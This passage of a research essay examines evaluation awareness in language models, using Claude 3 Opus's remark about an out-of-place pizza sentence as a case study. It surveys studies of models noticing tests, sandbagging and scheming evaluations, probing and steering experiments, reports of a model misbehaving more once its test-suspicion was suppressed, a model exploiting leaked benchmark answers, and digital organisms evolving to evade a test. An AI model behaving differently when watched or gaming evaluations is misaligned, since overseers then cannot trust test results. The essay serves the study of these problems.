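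The same models were much better at recognising scenarios that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Their explanations often mentioned how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. The pizza trial looked like a test because of its environment. The task itself was ordinary, since people often ask for a sentence from a long document.

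Li and colleagues treat how well a model recognises tests when asked directly as an upper limit, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test. Opus was not asked whether it was being tested, so its remark belongs with a different kind of measurement.

### Counting unprompted remarks

Researchers can also run a test as usual and count how often the model mentions, without being asked, that it might be under test. A second model usually grades the transcripts. In Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* (2025), this grader had to extract the words that showed awareness before classifying each transcript, which made its decisions easier to check.

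Apollo tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of a model's developers or users. In one evaluation for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a test in up to 33% of runs when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Models without written reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched off, did so in at most 1% of runs.

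Apollo could not tell whether those models had failed to notice the tests or had noticed without mentioning them, so a count of remarks gives only a minimum for how often models notice. Like those models, Claude 3 Opus did not write separate reasoning, so its remark in an ordinary answer is unusual by comparison. However, a recall test has little in common with Apollo's scenarios.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the purpose of some tests better than others. In the sandbagging evaluation, it sometimes explained exactly what the testers wanted to know. In evaluations of whether it would secretly act against its developers or users, Apollo found no reasoning that described the actual aim. The model often thought a planted memo was a test of whether it would stick to the goal in its instructions. When Apollo later showed it the transcripts and asked why the conversations had taken place, it almost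 always said they were tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend.

Souly and colleagues counted how often models remarked that they might be under test in sabotage scenarios, where the model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company. The pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 made no such remarks, but the researchers could not see its reasoning.

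These counts include hypothetical mentions. Models often raised the possibility of a test, carried on with the task, and later reasoned confidently as if the scenario were real. Souly and colleagues therefore checked separately whether Opus 4.5 seemed to believe its scenario, in which it was an assistant working inside Anthropic. It was less sure the scenario was real when the research concerned safety, but it rarely challenged the user outright. The pizza reply would count as a mention by these rules, and its "I suspect" would fit their category for an unsure model.

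Rates vary widely with the model and the test:

| Model | Setting | Share that mention or hint at a test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | Apollo Research, sandbagging | up to 33% |
| Four models without reasoning | Apollo Research, scheming | 1% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Souly and colleagues, sabotage | 26.5% to 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | Souly and colleagues, sabotage | 12.7% to 17.1% |
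| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Automated assessment, from Nolan | about 13% |
| Six open-weight models | Heidari and colleagues, honesty | 0.2% to 6.1% |

A percentage for how aware a model is would mean little without a description of the test. Sonnet 4.5's rate of evaluation awareness is two to three times as high in one setting as in another. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* puts its rate above 80% in some tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving.

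A model's instructions can also affect whether it shows evaluation awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open models in its survey made almost no remarks about being tested. When capable models did show awareness, it disappeared once the researchers removed instructions telling the models to reflect on their own thinking.

Models' frequent remarks about being tested have already made some results unusable. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often stated that it was in a test, according to a passage that Willison quotes. The company expected that Haiku would also have recognised the scenarios in runs where it did not say so. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment for the same reason.

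### Reading the distinction from internal activity

A model could register that something looks like a test without ever writing so. To look for this, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* describes how a team built probes for the open model Llama-3.3-70B:

1. They wrote pairs of texts that differed only in whether they indicated a test. In one pair, a user asks if the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, and the answer is "yes" in one version and "no" in the other.
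2. They recorded the model's activations at the answer in both versions.
3. They averaged the differences between the versions over all the pairs. The result is a list of numbers, or direction, that points from "real" towards "test".
4. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay in that direction, averaged over its tokens.

score = average over tokens of (activations · direction)

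The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. A prompt counts as a test if its score passes a threshold.

The team had 480 probes to choose from, one for each combination of six sets of training examples and 80 layers. The best reached an AUC of 0.829 on excerpts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, but its training examples came from the same dataset. The team preferred a probe that scored 0.816 and worked better on other material. A random direction scored 0.517. A classifier that used only a prompt's length scored 0.584, and one that used only its number of special characters scored 0.598.

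These comparisons make it unlikely that the probe simply measured length or punctuation. But benchmark questions also share a layout and a style, and *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* includes cases where the probe classified a real user's maths question as a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that, in an experiment that partly controlled for format and genre, probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and did not generalize to free-form prompts.

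The objection also applies to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025), which extended probing to 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its finding about size could mean that larger models are better at recognising tests, or just that they represent the format of a benchmark more clearly. A probe that relied on format would be little use for the pizza trial, where the clue was the topic of one sentence.

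Probe scores are also only loosely connected with what a model writes. Heidari and colleagues found a layer in each of six open models where a probe separated tests from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7. But the prompts the probe scored as most test-like were mostly not the ones where the model mentioned a test. The correlation between probe scores and these mentions never reached 0.19, and in four of the models a random direction correlated with the mentions at least as strongly.

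They then pushed the activations of four models towards the "test" side, much as Lindsey had injected concepts. This raised average awareness in the models' answers by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. So the direction can influence what a model writes about tests, even though it poorly predicts when the model will write about them.

### Evidence that recognition changes behaviour

People sometimes act differently when they know somebody is watching, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar effect in three open reasoning models. They found the activations that accompanied remarks about testing, then edited each model's weights to make such reasoning more or less common.

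Their main measurement used 150 pairs of harmful requests, such as one to forge an academic transcript. One request in each pair named a real institution, and the other named an obviously invented one. Before any editing, all three models complied far more often when the institution was invented. QwQ-32B complied with 69.7% of the requests that named invented institutions and 36.2% of those that named real ones. The table gives the compliance rates for requests that named real institutions.

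| Model | Unedited | Awareness raised | Awareness lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

In two models, compliance rose and fell with awareness. Qwen3 complied more when its awareness was edited in either direction, and much more when it was lowered. A model that recognises a test could therefore look safer or more dangerous than it is.

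The changes in test awareness may not have caused the changes in compliance, because the edits also changed how often the models described a situation as hypothetical. In QwQ, this rose from 32.0% to 71.2% on one set of prompts when awareness went up. The model may have complied because it treated the situation as one where nobody would be harmed, whether or not it treated it as a test. Damage from the editing itself could partly explain Qwen3's results. On two other sets of harmful requests, Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in compliance, which they thought might be because their judge had difficulty with partial refusals.

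Anthropic did a related experiment on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's *System Card* (2025) includes stress tests in unusual and extreme scenarios. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic found that internal representations of ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read emails meant to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these representations, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

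Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that this is what one would expect if the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. The evidence is stronger than a correlation because the researchers changed something inside the model and observed the effect. But a representation of suspicious content probably has other uses too, such as helping the model recognise a real fraud, so suppressing it might make the model less careful in general. Apollo's tests of Sonnet 4.5 found low rates of deception, but Nolan reports that Apollo could not rule out evaluation awareness as part of the reason.

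A simpler intervention is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the experiment with a note at the top of every prompt stating that this was an evaluation of the model's behaviour. With the note, the models mentioned testing more often and their bias fell sharply. The paper concludes that the models had probably not been treating the original prompts as tests, because if they had, the note would have made no difference. The experiment shows that information about a test can change behaviour, but it does not show that the models behaved differently because they believed they were being tested. A model might instead take such a note as a hint to be on its best behaviour.

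A model that recognises a test can also take a shortcut. In March 2026 Anthropic published an account of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Li and colleagues cite it as a case of a model cheating by exploiting its knowledge that it is being evaluated. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 11 "unintended solutions" in the multi-agent version of the test. After Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, the model still answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

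The score fell by only three questions. The 11 cases do not measure evaluation awareness, because a model can come across a leaked answer without suspecting a test. The episode also differs from the pizza trial more than any of the other evidence does, since Opus 3 took no shortcut.

### Whether the mention causes the behaviour

When a model mentions that it may be in a test and then behaves well, the mention may not be the cause. An implausible detail in the scenario could both prompt the remark and make the model careful, or the model might have settled on its answer before making the remark. Comparing runs with and without such remarks cannot distinguish these explanations, since the runs may differ in other ways.

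To test whether a model's written remarks about being in a test affect its behaviour, researchers have edited its reasoning. They add or remove such a remark, let the model continue from there, and check whether the outcome changes. The results so far conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two such studies. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that these edits changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

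The studies used different models and measured different things, so both results could be correct. A remark may matter more in a long task, where a model makes many decisions after writing it, than in a single answer. That is only a guess, and testing it would require running the same models in both settings.

Part of the disagreement may also come from treating all remarks about being tested alike. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divides them by the purpose the model suspects. When Qwen3-32B reasoned that a user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. Counting both as "awareness" could make opposite effects cancel out. Opus's guess about "paying attention" belongs with the tests of ability, and suspecting such a test gives a model a reason to answer the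 question.

A model can also recognise a test and change its behaviour without writing anything about it. To study this, researchers have trained a model to add type hints, a kind of optional label in Python code, only when it believes it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a search for answers from such a model that contain type hints but don't mention a test. The type hints in those answers reveal recognition that a count of remarks would miss. Because the researchers trained the model to behave this way, the work shows that silent recognition is possible but doesn't estimate how common it is in other models.

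The measured effects of evaluation awareness on behaviour have been small for most models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of the compliance gap by Sheshadri and colleagues. The compliance gap is the difference between how often a model complies when it has reason to think it is being observed and how often it complies when it has no such reason. The gap exceeded one percentage point in only five of 25 models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model remarks on testing significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic describes the effects on behaviour so far as "only modest".

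## Why researchers still cite the pizza remark

Researchers now measure evaluation awareness with hundreds of transcripts and a dozen models at a time. Some still mention the pizza reply, a single answer to a recall test, but not always to support the same claim.

Li and colleagues treat the remark as a historical starting point. In the background section of their benchmark paper, they write that evaluation awareness "was first noted anecdotally in Claude 3 Opus", cite the model card, and then turn to later measurements. None of their results depends on the anecdote. But they describe Opus as speculating about a "retrieval prompt", when the suspicion it expressed was about one sentence in the documents. Suspicion of the prompt would have meant doubting the person who asked the question, and Opus expressed no such doubt.

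*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* cites the reply in support of something larger, that models understand their own nature and context.

Owain Evans, an alignment researcher who worked on the Situational Awareness Dataset, saw the episode as the kind of evidence his team wanted to improve on. When the interviewer raised it in *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, a 2024 interview, Evans agreed that Opus had recognised "a likely test", but said that people on Twitter often see "impressive but isolated anecdotes". His team had tested 19 models on about 12,000 questions to find out whether such abilities were systematic or just luck on a single question.

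Neither Evans nor the interviewer remembered the details well. Evans described a pizza recipe hidden in Shakespeare. The interviewer recalled Claude asking why somebody was testing it, though the published reply contains no question.

Evans also had evidence about Opus beyond a single reply. In one task, models wrote long answers about themselves and their situation. Opus guessed that it might be part of a research study on self-awareness in language models, which was true but not stated in the question. The team sampled answers at temperature 1, so one good guess could have been luck, but Evans said, without giving a count, that they saw such insights too often for luck to be the whole explanation. Unlike a question about pizza toppings, a prompt that asks a model to describe itself hints that somebody is studying it. His results suggest that Opus was good at guessing why people ask it questions,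 but they don't show how often it would volunteer a guess while searching a long document.

### A place among 26 anecdotes

Dharna and colleagues give the episode its own entry in *AI Finds A Way*, titled "Claude 3 Realizes It Is Being Tested". They focus on behaviour that surprised researchers who were working on something else, and mostly leave out staged demonstrations, in which testers set out to see whether a model will manipulate or coerce people. The pizza reply qualifies because Anthropic was measuring recall.

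Their list of sources names only Albert's post for this entry, which repeats his overstatements without correcting them.

Dharna and colleagues were more careful with another famous story, in which GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. They consulted the evaluators' report and explained that researchers had suggested hiring a worker and passed on the model's messages. They could have qualified the pizza story in the same way by citing the Claude 3 model card, where Anthropic wrote that such remarks appeared only "in certain instances".

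Some researchers call the remark "a weak form of meta-cognition" because Opus answered the question and also commented on how artificial the test was. Even "weak" meta-cognition is too strong a term, since commenting on a task does not require self-monitoring.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the anecdote shows. Dharna and colleagues introduce it by saying awareness of being tested "does not itself show exploitation", but matters because a model that recognises an evaluation may behave differently in it. In their discussion, however, they cite the same entry to support the claim that retraining a model after each newly discovered exploit cannot reliably stop it from exploiting other weaknesses. The pizza trial involved neither an exploit nor any retraining, so it does not support this claim. It illustrates the earlier point well enough, but the evidence that recognition changes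 behaviour has to come from other cases.

### Organisms that played dead

Dharna and colleagues give an example of changed behaviour from an experiment with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional random mutations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes the experiment more fully. *AI Finds A Way* is the sequel to that collection.

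Organisms in this experiment could perform tasks that let them run their code faster, and so replicate faster. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without those benefits affecting the results, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

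Replication rates stayed level at first, then started to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. The organisms appeared not to replicate in the test, so the system kept them, and they then replicated faster in the normal environment. Lehman's collection compares this to playing dead in front of a predator.

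Dharna and colleagues attribute the discovery to Wilke and colleagues, including Ofria, who published *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* in 2001. That study's main result was a different one, confirming a prediction that selection favours the cluster of related genotypes with the highest average replication rate. The team tested this by evolving 40 pairs of populations, with a mutation rate four times as high in one of each pair.

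The organisms changed their behaviour without comment, while Opus remarked that it might be under test but still gave the answer the testers wanted. Dharna and colleagues sensibly use this difference to warn people who hope to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. If simple programs can respond to a test without any readable reasoning, a language model might too.

But they also credit the organisms with an "understanding of the test", which isn't needed to explain the result. Ofria's system deleted fast organisms that kept replicating, so any mutation that halted replication on those particular inputs would have helped a fast organism survive, even if the organism did not understand what the inputs meant.

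The organisms also had far more opportunity than Opus to adapt to their test. They received the same inputs over many generations, and the system spared those that appeared to do badly. Opus gained nothing by mentioning a test, and nothing it wrote in one trial could affect the next. A closer parallel would be a model that is repeatedly given the same evaluation during training and rewarded according to the outcome.

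### Whether Opus was first

Opus was not the first computer program to recognise a test. Ofria's organisms did so earlier, as did Volkswagen's emissions software, which regulators exposed in 2015. Li and colleagues presumably meant the first language model, but they cite only the model card for this. Anthropic does not claim there that Opus was the first, and Albert spoke only of his own experience.

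The idea that a language model might recognise an evaluation is older than the pizza story. Evans said his team started work on its benchmark, which includes a task on recognising evaluations, months before the posts about Claude 3.

There may also be earlier remarks that no one published. Dharna and colleagues explain that researchers usually pass such stories on by word of mouth. The pizza reply is an early and unusually well-known example, but calling it the first would require searching older models' answers, and Li and colleagues report no such search.

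### Why this example lasted

Li and colleagues give the early date as a reason for mentioning the episode. Dharna and colleagues point to its relevance to safety and say they prefer accounts by the researchers involved. Albert's account fits that preference, since he worked for the developer and wrote about his own team's tests.

Two other reasons seem likely, although none of these researchers states them. The reply is short enough to print in full, and the phrase about a joke or a test fits into one sentence of a background section. Opus also stated both its suspicion and the reason for it in plain English, so a researcher can quote the remark without the explanation that citing a probe requires.

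Researchers probably also cite the remark because its subject is easy to understand. Anyone can see that figs and prosciutto are out of place among essays on startups, but a reader needs some knowledge of AI safety research to see why a planted memo looks like an alignment test. Evans's faulty memory fits this explanation, because he remembered the pizza and forgot what surrounded it.

### The lesson for test design

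The episode led Anthropic to warn about contrived tests and Albert to call for more realistic ones. Neither explained how an artificial needle would spoil a measurement, but it could do so in two ways.

A conspicuous needle could inflate the recall score even if the model never suspected a test. Dharna and colleagues worry about a different problem, that a model might recognise the test and behave differently because of it. This should matter much more in a test of honesty or obedience than in a recall test, where a model that suspects a test usually has little reason to do anything except answer.

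Some testers went on using conspicuous needles, such as the pizza toppings in *CryptoX*, which came out nearly a year after Albert's post.

Testers can avoid the problem by asking about something that already belongs in the text. Anthropic had done this in the Claude 3 model card, which reports results from QuALITY, a test made up of multiple-choice questions about short stories. Its designers chose questions that people could not answer correctly after quickly skimming the story. Opus answered 90.5% correctly when given one worked example and 89.2% when given none. QuALITY is older than the pizza episode, so it was not a response to it. Its stories are no longer than about 10,000 words and would fill less than a tenth of Opus's context window.

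*Long-Span Question-Answering* (2024), which came out three months after Claude 3, includes questions about the plots of stories and film scripts. One is about what happened when a trade ship reached the waters of Kush. Opus correctly replied that pirates led by Belit, the Queen of the Black Coast, attacked it. Both the question and its answer came from the story, so Opus had no out-of-place sentence to remark on.

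Natural questions are harder to score than needle tests, which have one expected answer, because people can describe the same plot event in many ways. The researchers used an automatic judge to compare answers, and in many cases where the other systems were also right, it favoured Opus for giving more detail. Opus did not find these answers by reading the whole story, because a search step first selected about 4,000 tokens of text for each system.

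A model may also know a plot already. Other questions in the same set concern Buffy the vampire slayer and a group of people who escape from dinosaurs by helicopter, and a model could answer those from memory. It could not do so with an invented claim about pizza unless the claim had since been published. A tester could get both advantages by inserting an invented fact that suits the text and contradicts nothing else in it, such as a new anecdote about a founder in an essay on startups.

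### Why realism may not be enough

A test can be recognisable even without an odd sentence in it. For example, school exams often include multiple-choice questions about a short story, so a model could recognise that format even if every question suited the text.

Tests based on real conversations avoid the exam format but can contain other clues that they are tests. Li and colleagues examined a method that Williams and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which testers replace the assistant's last answer in a real conversation with one written by another model. Li's team replaced up to nine messages at the end of the conversation. However many they replaced, the identity of the original assistant still accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed to other models.

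A model taking such a test might therefore notice that the earlier answers are not in its own style. But all the conversations in this experiment came from real use. The result shows that the original assistant's style continues to affect the ratings, not that a model can use that style to identify a test.

Ofria tried to make his test more realistic too, by changing the test inputs to match the random mix that organisms received in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise because the organisms had evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time.

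A simplified calculation shows why this worked. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability p, independently in the test and in the normal environment, and has one opportunity in each. It survives the test if it does not perform the task there, and benefits if it performs the task afterwards:

chance of surviving and benefiting = (1 − p) × p

An organism cannot survive the test if it always performs the task, and it cannot benefit if it never does. Its best strategy is to perform the task with probability p = 1/2, which gives it a 25% chance of both surviving and benefiting. Making the test more realistic cannot defeat this strategy, because the organism does not have to recognise the test.

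Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates down each family line and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to monitor it in ordinary use. That removes the need to imitate real conditions, but a harmful action can happen before anyone detects it.
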